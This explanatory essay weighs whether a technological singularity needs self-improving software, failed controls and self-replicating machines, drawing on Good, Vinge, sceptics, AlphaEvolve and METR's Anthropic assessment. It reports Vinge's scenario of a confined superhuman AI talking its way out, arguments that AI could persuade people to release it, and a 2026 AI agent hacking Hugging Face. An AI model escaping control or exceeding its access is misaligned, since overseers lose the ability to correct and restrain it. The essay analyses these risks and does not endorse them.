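# Does the technological singularity depend on implausible preconditions? Self-programming software, missing controls and self-replicating machines

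## What is the technological singularity, and what do sceptics say it requires?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine-driven technological change becomes too fast for people to predict or control. In most versions, this happens because artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work of improving machines, so progress is no longer limited by the speed of human researchers. Some sceptics doubt that machines can think at all. Others raise more practical objections. They accept a good deal about machine intelligence but argue that a singularity would also require software that programs and improves itself, developers who leave out safety controls, and machines that reproduce both themselves and the supply chain they depend on.

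The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip people quickly and at some stage to take control. The statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen, first in 1959 and then at length in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

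Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People still quote this conclusion, but according to a Gizmodo article on Good, writers tend to omit the proviso. They also tend to omit the paper's opening sentence, in which Good ties human survival to building such a machine early.

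In Good's account, the explosion would happen whether or not the machine was docile, and the proviso applies only to the "last invention": people can safely leave the inventing to the machine only if it is docile. Good had therefore already distinguished rapid progress from human control in 1965. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis that starts from Good's paragraph, uses "singularity" only for the explosion, in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines in turn.

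In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) forecast that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He brought the ideas of runaway growth and loss of control back together, describing the event as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He also quoted Good's proviso but did not trust it, because he thought such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

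Vinge thought people could not keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. He also doubted that built-in rules would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a weaker product, and competitors would favour an unrestricted one.

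Vinge, the singularity's best-known advocate, described a world in which it never comes. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the design work behind it. Automating that work is very nearly the self-improvement that sceptics say the singularity requires, and Vinge expected machines to achieve it.

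### Three outcomes under one word

It helps to split the singularity into three outcomes. *Runaway progress* means AI capability grows faster and faster because AI does the research. *Loss of control* means people can no longer correct, restrict or stop AI systems. *Material independence* means machines can maintain and reproduce their hardware without human labour.

Any of these could happen without the others. A laboratory might have AI systems do all its research very quickly and still keep a working off switch. A computer worm with ordinary, fixed abilities might spread too widely for anyone to remove. A company could spend fifty years building a robotic industry that does everything from mining to making finished chips, with human managers giving the orders throughout.

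The summer 2026 dispute over whether the singularity has already happened runs into this difficulty. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says it has, as Elon Musk did a few weeks earlier, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places humanity in the "foothills". The Week takes Altman to mean that humankind can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself, which is a claim about progress. The scientist Gary Marcus replies that none of these executives has defined the term. He adds that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off", which is a claim about control. The two claims could both be true, though Marcus also denies the one about progress.

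### What the sceptics ask for

A blog exchange of January 2011 contains most of the dispute over hands and factories. Michael Anissimov had called the singularity the single biggest threat to humanity. He wrote that advanced AIs will work around the clock, redesign themselves, spread copies to "any available computers" and develop self-replicating technologies, including "machines that draw carbon from the air to build carbon robots". Futurismic's *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Singularity* reproduces more of his post, including his worry that a powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the breadth of human ability) would have no automatic reason to be friendly. People wipe out thousands of species a year in pursuit of other goals, and he saw no reason an AGI could not do the same to people.

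In *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, a reply published on *Discover* magazine's site on 21 January, Munkittrick (2011) asks how an AGI would do the things predicted of it, such as remove the atmosphere. In his view, Skynet, the military AI in the Terminator films, depended on two irrational decisions by its makers. They connected it directly to the network that controls the nuclear weapons, and they linked it to a fleet of robot soldiers. He argues that the same program started on a closed network would stay there. If it escaped and infected every other computer, it would still be unable to handle physical objects. It could launch the missiles, but that would destroy the infrastructure that powers it, and Munkittrick expects self-preservation to be a basic feature of any real AGI.

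He gives two answers to the familiar objection that a clever AI could persuade someone to release it. First, he argues that expert scientists would not be fooled by a system they helped to program. Second, even if they were, it would make little difference, because a few duped people could not give the AI an economy in which machines run every stage of production without human help. He sees no reason to worry until there is an economy of "solely robot labor".

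His answer about duped scientists has become less convincing. Vinge had already given a reason to doubt it, and in July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI technology hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone having to be hypnotised. According to The Week, even Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, two University of Sydney professors who reject talk of a coming superintelligence, blame the hack on a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI.

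The point about the economy is much stronger, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Munkittrick draws. An AI that depends on people has a reason not to kill them, but that doesn't mean people would stay in charge. If they keep supplying it with electricity and chips because it earns them money, it has no pressing need to be able to do physical work itself.

The two bloggers differ over what comes first. Anissimov lists self-replicating machinery among the things an advanced AI would invent, while Munkittrick treats it as something people would have to build and hand over before an AI could do much harm. Neither argues for his ordering at length. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, took a position close to Munkittrick's. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a forum collection of objections and replies, quotes his remark that human development required fingers and bodies as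 well as intellect, and that he does not see how machines will close that gap. The one-sentence reply printed under it cites progress in robotics.

In *Could the Singularity Happen Without Human Intervention?*, a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Maciamo Hay treats recursive self-improvement as a prerequisite of the intelligence explosion. The term covers any process in which AI's improvements to AI raise its capacity to make further improvements, but Hay means the strict version, in which the machine redesigns its own software and hardware without help. Hay thinks it reasonable to assume that an AI of human intelligence, or slightly above, could improve its own code, but sees a problem with the hardware.

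Hardware would stall the process. A computer "can think but cannot act beyond the digital realm", so better code could improve it only up to the limits of its chips. Chips also wear out, and an AI that could not move to new machines would slow down and deteriorate with age. Hay concludes that the singularity will not happen unless people willingly help with the hardware, or build robots that can fetch raw materials and make machines on their own.

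In an article for the IEET, Hay calls doing either irresponsible and says that granting an AGI free rein over machines "simply isn't a sane thing to do". Unlike Munkittrick's forecast, this is advice. It would support a forecast only if developers act sanely, which Hay does not seem to assume. Hay also warns that an AI might get hold of autonomous vehicles, humanoid robots and 3-D printers, and asks how anyone could keep a supercomputer away from other machines when nearly every device is on a network. Vinge had flatly denied the premise that developers would act sanely, writing that every advance in automation brings such a military and economic advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first.

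The objection that software cannot improve itself comes from people other than Munkittrick and Hay. Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who also works on theories of the brain, says in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* that intelligence comes largely from experience and training and "isn't a matter of writing software".

The forum essay *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* comes closest to stating all three demands in one place. It was written to dissuade donors from funding the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It asks whether explosive self-improvement is logically, physically and economically possible. It says that an AI would need either the support of a whole technological civilisation or command of advanced nanotechnology. The essay also calls it odd that creators skilled enough to build such an AI would forget to limit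 the time, space and energy it may use.

The essay uses a thought experiment to show that knowledge is of limited use without the material means to apply it. A hundred of the world's best scientists and strategists are sent back to fight the Roman Empire, each with a machine gun. The Romans adapt, and the visitors run out of ammunition. Despite their knowledge of the future, they cannot make more, because Rome lacks the industry needed to produce it. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an AI built today, unlike the visitors, would already have a modern industry around it.

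Put together from these pieces, the sceptical argument looks like this:

1. The singularity requires software that programs and improves itself without human researchers, and such software is impossible or a long way off.
2. It requires developers who connect that software to networks and machines without effective controls, and sane developers will not do so.
3. It requires machines that can reproduce themselves, together with the mines, factories and power stations they depend on, and nobody is close to building those.
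4. All of these conditions must hold together.
5. Several unlikely things are less likely together than any of them is alone.

Therefore the singularity is very unlikely.

This list combines several sources. Hay would remove the doubt about self-improving software, and Munkittrick does not raise it. The forum essay comes closest to containing the whole list, but in it either nanotechnology or ordinary human support could meet the material demand.

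The claim that all the conditions must hold at once is the weak point in the sceptics' argument, because the conditions needed depend on which outcome "the singularity" refers to. The table lists what each outcome would need.

| Outcome | Self-programming software? | Missing or failed controls? | Self-reproducing machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway progress | Yes, at least for the research itself | No, if people permit the research | Only if people stop supplying hardware |
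| Loss of control | Sceptics usually assume so; a fixed system could also escape | Yes | Munkittrick's view: yes, before an AI can do serious harm |
| Material independence | Not in principle | No, if people want it built | Yes, by definition |

No row in the table has an unqualified yes in all three columns. The full list of preconditions applies only if "singularity" means that machines advance rapidly, escape their makers' control and then operate without them. Some advocates use the word to mean all three, and Anissimov's post comes close, but Good's 1965 argument does not.

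### What a list of preconditions does to a probability

The remaining force of the argument is arithmetical. For three conditions A, B and C, the chance that all of them hold is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Every factor below 1 shrinks the product, so a longer list gives a lower probability. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, applied this rule to Vinge's story, in which human-level AI arrives within a hundred years, rapidly and repeatedly raises its own intelligence, and thereby transforms the world beyond recognition. Nielsen argued that nobody understands minds well enough to justify a probability outside 10% to 90% for either of the first two steps, or outside 20% to 90% for the last. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ends gives just over 70%. With more moderate ranges he got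 roughly 1% to 50%. He was struck that even someone who is stubbornly pessimistic at every step still gets a one in five hundred chance of the human era ending, which is not negligible.

Adding more steps lowers the estimate further. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) assign probabilities to ten steps needed for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The steps include suitable algorithms (60%), a way for AI to learn faster than people (40%), running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%) and avoiding derailment by regulation (70%). Multiplied together, the ten probabilities give 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say the result would be unfair if they had ignored parallel paths or used probabilities that do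 not take the earlier steps as given, but they deny doing either.

An example with invented numbers shows how much those errors can matter. If each of the three preconditions has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

But the three conditions may well be correlated, because software that can improve itself would probably also be good at finding holes in its controls and at designing robots. Suppose that self-improving software, once it exists, makes failed controls 60% likely and self-reproducing machines 70% likely. The product is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 12.6%. If the outcome does not need self-reproducing machines, the product is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. This is more than six times the starting figure, even though the estimate for self-improving software is still 30%.

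Vinge listed several possible routes to superhuman intelligence besides a thinking computer, including close links between people and machines and biological improvement of the human brain. An independent route with a 10% chance of success would raise the 18% to about 26%.

Correlation can also lower the joint chance, which optimistic versions of this calculation tend to overlook. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that if transformative AI were close, regulation and the risk of war would increase as governments and rivals reacted. Developers might respond similarly by strengthening safety controls. If self-improving software frightened them enough to reduce the chance of missing controls to 10%, while the chance of self-replicating machines stayed at 70%, the joint chance would be 2.1%, lower than if the preconditions were independent.

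Critics of AI risk have long objected that the case for it needs many things to be true together. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* calls the case for a sudden intelligence explosion "strongly conjunctive" for this reason, and writes the probability of such an explosion as the probability that its five main premises all hold. A commenter in the forum thread *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* says the same of MIRI's account of the threat, because the argument has many stages, with several alternatives at each.

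Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, calls the error he sees in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains it with a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March Trump had cleared four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets put the nomination at 75%. A candidate who has won four times against expectation is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later percentages should have risen. It is hard to make that adjustment in advance for successes one does not expect. Trump did not need the last stage, a convention fight, because he already had enough delegates.

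Arbital adds that people shy away from extreme probabilities and give middling ones. As a result, Yudkowsky writes, "you can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero" by dividing it into enough stages. He advises giving up the method altogether.

That goes too far, because the multiplication rule is a theorem and Nielsen's use of it allowed any result from 0.2% to 70%. The mistakes are in the inputs, which a reader can check one at a time. Removing the robot requirement from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, on the ground that research needs no robots, raises it only from 0.4% to about 0.7%. Removing the cost threshold instead raises it to 2.5%. Their estimate is low mostly because of the price of computing and the requirement that AI do nearly all human work by a fixed date. Very little of their pessimism concerns whether AI could speed up AI research.

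Advocates' favourite reply, that any one of several routes would be enough, inflates a probability just as a list of necessary steps deflates it. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI able to do science and engineering has many separate advantages, such as speed or mathematical skill, any of which would let it quickly outperform people. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, makes a similar case about disaster in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022), arguing that most possible outcomes are ruinous and few are safe. Five independent routes at 30% each give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds, but if all five depend on the same unsolved problem, the chance may be no higher than 30%.

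One reply to the forum post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* calls the question a false dichotomy. Anyone can logically rewrite a set of alternative routes as a set of joint requirements, or the reverse. For example, "the AI gets its hardware" can be treated as one more requirement, or as two alternative routes in which either robots build the chips or people sell them.

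## Can software improve itself without people?

Runaway progress requires software that can take over the work of improving AI. Most arguments that such software is implausible are based on the idea of a single program that rewrites itself. AI companies improve their systems differently, so several, but not all, of these arguments fail.

### Compilers, browsers and frozen weights

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, thinks programs that write programs are nothing new. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026), he recalls how early programmers working in assembly language, a notation very close to the machine's own instructions, dismissed Fortran as "not real programming". A Fortran programmer writes something closer to ordinary algebra, and a compiler, itself a program, turns it into machine instructions. Later languages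 hid more and more of the machinery, until one command could set off thousands of operations. Kaplan regards a chatbot prompt in plain English as the end point of this development. He sees no threshold that AI has crossed, because the programmer's job has always been to turn a specification into something a computer can run.

Kaplan also argues that improvement stops. Suppose a programmer writes a browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page, then cuts this to one second, then to a tenth of a second. No matter how good the programmer is, the browser will never fetch the page before the user asks for it. He thinks virtually all real processes level off like this.

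He concedes that it is "entirely feasible" for AI systems to improve themselves autonomously and in small steps, and denies only that the process could accelerate indefinitely. Even in his example, the browser becomes a hundred times faster. AI research that levelled off after a hundredfold gain would still look like a singularity to most people living through it, so he needs a reason to think the plateau is near.

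The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used the compiler to make a different point in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 *New Yorker* essay. He was answering the worry that AI programs will design better and better versions of themselves without end, as Olsen describes it in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang argues that a tool's output does not make the tool smarter. Some compilers also rewrite programs to run faster, and since a compiler is a program, a programmer can feed it its own code. The new compiler runs faster, but the programs it produces run no faster than those the old one produced.

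The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggests in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that the first pass might make such a compiler roughly 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more passes the gain would be zero. To get any further, somebody has to think of a better way to optimise code.

The objection that best fits today's systems comes from Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, who argued in August 2026 that a model's weights are frozen. Weights are the numbers inside a trained neural network that determine what it does. Ordinary use doesn't change them, so a chatbot answers its millionth question with the same network as its first. Riemer and Peter add that the model has no goals of its own and that every improvement happens within a process that people started.

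Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, makes a related objection from within machine learning, finding "no mechanistic path" from present AI to the recursive improvement that a singularity requires. Such a path would need systems that keep learning from new experience without losing what they already know. When a standard neural network trains only on a new task, its weights shift to suit that task and it loses the older skill. Engineers can prevent this by mixing stored examples of the old task with the new ones, but Erden considers that impractical for a machine that will meet millions of different situations. A chatbot does adapt to what a user tells it during a conversation, but Erden does not count this as learning, because nothing in the network changes.

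Erden objects to the present method of building AI but is not sceptical about the singularity itself. The same paper proposes a new design, modelled on how evolution reuses old parts in new organisms, which Erden expects to make recursive improvement possible. The objection fails if present methods can improve AI by some route other than a single network that learns throughout its life.

### What counts as self-improvement

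Yampolskiy distinguishes between self-modifying, self-improving and recursively self-improving software. Self-modification need not make a program better. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to avoid detection. Self-improvement means tuning a program while its basic method stays the same. A genetic algorithm, for example, breeds and selects better settings, but its progress slows once it has found the easy gains.

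In recursive self-improvement, the system must also get better at improving itself. It must repeatedly replace its own method with a fundamentally different one, with each version better than the last at producing its successor. Inventing a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not. In 2015 Yampolskiy called this a purely theoretical concept with no working example. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, applied his scale to current language models and to agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools to carry out tasks of many steps. They classed virtually all of these systems as self-improving in the weaker sense and found no deployed system that was convincingly recursive.

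Yampolskiy also collects theoretical obstacles to recursive self-improvement, including the difficulty of testing. A system that rewrites itself has to test whether the new version is better, but most changes improve one ability and weaken another. If one version plays better chess and the other better poker, it is unclear which is more intelligent. The system would also need a way to test for intelligence above its own level, which Yampolskiy describes as an unsolved problem.

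This difficulty is real, but it does not arise everywhere. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who could never write a fast sorting program can still run two of them and see which finishes first. Similarly, a system can recognise a successor that is better than itself when results can be timed or compared with known answers, but it may not be able to when success is a matter of taste or takes years to show.

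Self-improving software may also be limited in how much information it can gain. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney about a program that outputs an improved program, which outputs another, and so on. Mahoney measures what each version contains by its algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reconstruct it. A computer can reconstruct version *n* from just the first program and the number *n*, by running the sequence until it reaches that version. Writing down *n* takes about log *n* digits, so the information that later versions add to the first program grows no faster than log *n*. After a million rounds, that is at most about 20 binary digits. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

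The proof is sound for a program sealed off from the world. But a program can become far more skilled without containing much more information in Mahoney's sense, so the bound restricts ability less than it seems to. The rules of Go fit on a page, and programs that learned by playing against themselves became better at the game than any person. The bound also stops applying once the program can take in new data or experimental results, as any working research process does.

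### Doing a task and improving at it

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, presented six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence at a workshop in February 2016. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people within 30 or 40 years, but in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* he doubted that this growth would follow. He thought one of his strongest arguments was that people who argue for a singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it.

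Walsh was disputing Chalmers's remark that if machine learning produces a human-level AI, people will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and so get something better. Walsh saw no reason to expect that. Deep learning had greatly improved speech and image recognition, mainly through bigger networks and more data, but a system that recognises speech better does not help improve deep learning. "The deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves", he wrote. People had made every advance in the algorithms, slowly and with effort. He added that people also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general.

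In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied to all six arguments. On this one, he says that a superintelligent system would by definition outperform people in every field, including AI research, so it could improve its successor up to whatever limit physics allows. He grants that nobody knows whether intelligence can be improved this way, and calls Walsh's objection "probably the strongest" of the six.

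Yampolskiy's reply describes what a superintelligent system could do, but Walsh is asking how a system that is good at ordinary tasks would become superintelligent. The better answer is that the tasks have changed. In 2016 the impressive systems recognised speech and pictures, and neither skill is any use for building a neural network. Language models now write software, and training programs are software, so the models' ordinary work overlaps with the work of improving them.

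They overlap only partly, so part of Walsh's distinction still matters. A programmer who can fix any bug in a training program may have no idea for a better learning algorithm.

### How one model leads to the next

The main reply to the arguments from the compiler and the frozen weights is that no program has to rewrite itself. Yampolskiy noted in 2015 that if nearly all of a system's code changes from one generation to the next, it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He suggested thinking instead of a system that builds a different and better one, as Good's argument had already done.

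Building a better model today takes roughly six kinds of work:

1. Someone has an idea for a change, perhaps a different network design or a new mix of data. Language models can propose such changes in large numbers. Telling the good ones from the bad usually takes an experiment.
2. Someone writes the code, from the training program down to the low-level routines that run on the chips. AI can take over this work most readily, because code can be run and tested at once, and AI companies already give it a good deal of it.
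3. Someone prepares the training data and the environments. An environment is a practice task with a score, such as a broken program that the model has to repair. Models can write practice problems and grade the answers.
4. The training run adjusts the new model's weights, which can take months on thousands of chips. Software has always done the adjusting. People watch for faults, and an agent could do that too, but the computing still takes time.
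5. Someone evaluates the result. Automatic tests can cover any skill that has checkable answers. For the rest, developers use human judges or let another model judge, which is cheaper and less reliable.
6. Someone chooses what to try next and which experiments get the chips. An AI system can make this choice as well, but it is hard to train one to choose well when the verdict on a choice may take months to arrive.

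Riemer and Peter are right that the model in use does not change, but the frozen-weights objection looks much weaker if models can help to build their successors. A frozen model can propose ideas, write code and grade test answers, and this work produces another model with new weights. If the new model is better at the same work, it can help to make a third, and every model in the series could stay frozen after its training ended.

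Developers also choose to freeze a finished model's weights, for practical reasons that include the forgetting Erden describes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe experimental systems that do alter weights directly, one of which applies a kind of artificial evolution to small add-on sets of weights.

Catastrophic forgetting does not prevent a new model from improving on an old one. Erden's own illustration shows that a network loses the old task if it learns the tasks in sequence and keeps both if it learns them in parallel. A company that trains a successor can put old and new data into the same run. Erden has in mind cases like a household robot that has to learn where its new owner keeps the saucepans. Combined retraining would be hopeless for such a robot, but a company with a data centre can pay to do it.

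Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a sceptical talk from 2016, says that to believe in rapid self-improvement, one has to believe that an electronic mind could redesign itself and move into the new design without relearning everything at human speed. A successor trained from scratch does have to relearn nearly everything, but it learns from stored data on fast chips, so this takes electricity and months of computing, where a person needs decades. Those months still limit how quickly one generation can follow another.

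Chiang's compiler is a poor model of this process because it gets no new information. Each pass uses the same code and the same ideas about optimisation. Research involves trying something, measuring the result and keeping what worked. Chiang does not deny that recursive improvement can happen this way. *Until Its Time Comes*, a blog reply to his essay, quotes his view that it happens at the level of human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. If so, the question is how much of that civilisation's research AI can do, which the compiler example cannot answer.

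Kaplan and the two Sydney professors all stress that AI systems have no goals of their own. That may matter for loss of control, but progress can still run away if people supply the goal. "Make the next model score higher" is enough, and plenty of people are willing to supply it.

People do start every loop, but that doesn't mean they have to take part in each round. If they only press a button, the loop can run at machine speed. It is limited by human speed when each round waits for people to judge the results. If judging takes a fifth of the cycle, automating everything else can make the cycle at most five times faster.

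Zhang, Yuan and Zhang give a better reason to think that people, or at least something outside the model, will remain necessary. Models that criticise and revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback their reasoning sometimes gets worse. Training models on earlier models' output, even as a small share of the data, can cause "model collapse", in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original data. Both problems appear when a system relies on its own output, and an outside check, such as running the code, gives it independent information to learn from.

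They go further and argue that fully autonomous improvement would require a model to have something like a working description of itself, which they do not find in current models. That seems too strict a requirement for progress. Erden calls today's neural networks incomprehensible even to the people who build them, yet those people have kept building better ones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to the idea of a program that rewrites itself. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each change instead.

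The system starts with one simple coding agent, a frozen language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The archive also keeps mediocre agents, because a change that looks useless now may lead to a good one later.

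After 80 rounds, the system had given itself better editing tools, a way to manage long inputs and a procedure for reviewing its proposed solutions. Its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Both scores more than doubled even though the language model's weights did not change.

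The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements could not feed back into the ability to improve. This version did worse than the full system, which is modest evidence that the full system became better at improving itself and bears directly on Walsh's objection. Walsh would question the experiment's assumption that an agent which scores higher on coding tests is also better at modifying itself. The assumption is plausible for an agent made of code, but less so in the Polyglot runs, where one model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) rewrote the code and another (OpenAI's o3-mini) took the tests.

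The gains should be discounted somewhat. The first agent was deliberately basic, so part of the improvement may have been rediscovering what human engineers had already built into other agents. The researchers think SWE-bench tasks had probably appeared in the models' training data, although that alone would not explain why the score rose while the model stayed the same.

People still supplied most of what made the system work. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the language models. The researchers wrote the first agent, chose the tests, and set the rules for keeping agents and picking parents, which the system could not change. They also ran it in an isolated environment under human oversight. Of the six kinds of work, the agents came up with ideas and wrote the code, automatic tests handled the evaluation, and a fixed rule determined what to try next. The system did not produce a new language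 model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that agents could in principle rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but left this for later because of the computing it would take.

People gave the agents a general aim, to raise a test score, and the agents wrote the specification for each change themselves. Kaplan's history of programming does not cover this, because in it a person always provides the specification and the computer translates it.

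AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in the same year, did help make a new model. It keeps a collection of programs, asks a language model to modify them, scores the results automatically and adds the best correct ones to the collection. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Google DeepMind applied it to a kernel (a small, heavily used routine) that multiplies matrices during the training of its Gemini models. The kernel's speed depends on how it divides large matrices into blocks, and the best division depends on the chip. AlphaEvolve found better divisions than human experts had, without any description of the hardware. The kernel became 23% faster on average. This shortened Gemini's training by a smaller percentage, since the kernel does only part of the work.

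By May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) had reported that AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of a large model at the payments company Klarna. Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described the system's work on Google's AI chips (TPUs) as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Hay had expected self-improvement to stall at the hardware, because a computer cannot act there. A computer can evidently help design chips, though people and factories still have to make them.

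None of this is recursive self-improvement in Yampolskiy's strict sense. A faster kernel lets Google train the same kind of model with less computing, but it does not by itself make the next model better at finding faster kernels. It could do so indirectly if Google uses the saved computing to train a more capable model.

People also set up each problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes what a programmer must provide before the search begins: instructions drawn from expert knowledge, initial code, and an evaluator to score the results. The evaluator is easy to write for a kernel, because it only has to check whether the answer is right and measure the speed. Scoring a new learning algorithm reliably might require training a large model with it.

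## How much of AI research does AI now do?

AlphaEvolve sped up one routine in the training of Gemini, and people did most of the work around it. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a much larger share of the research at the leading companies, though the share depends on the task. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It also runs experiments, often with human help. People still set the research priorities, and no known AI system has produced its own successor unaided.

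The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, donations fund METR and it takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

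### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was about to stop it.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of the material its team saw. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, the history of Anthropic's gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. The team also interviewed about 15 key employees, though the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

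Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore relied heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

METR had reasons to expect little acceleration, since improvements tend to get harder to find and much of AI progress comes from using more computing power. Research would therefore have to speed up a great deal before the overall pace changed noticeably. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

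METR measured a higher figure. It found that Anthropic's AECI, an index that combines benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The AECI is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

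This figure is the slope of a line on one scale, so it does not mean that the models are twice as capable or twice as useful to customers. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The team would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3, and its members did not all agree.

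METR is confident that computing power did not cause the scores to rise faster. Anthropic was already training its models with more and more computing power before October 2025, so only a faster increase could explain the change, and METR ruled that out. Help from AI could explain it, but so could new staff, better data or good ideas.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, the old pace is 1, the increase is 0.9, and AI supplies about 0.7 of that 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would then be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as it used to.

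The 80% share is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company working without Claude, so it inferred the share from indirect evidence. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

### What the estimate depends on

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
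| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 |
| Range across METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from other laboratories included | 1.4 |

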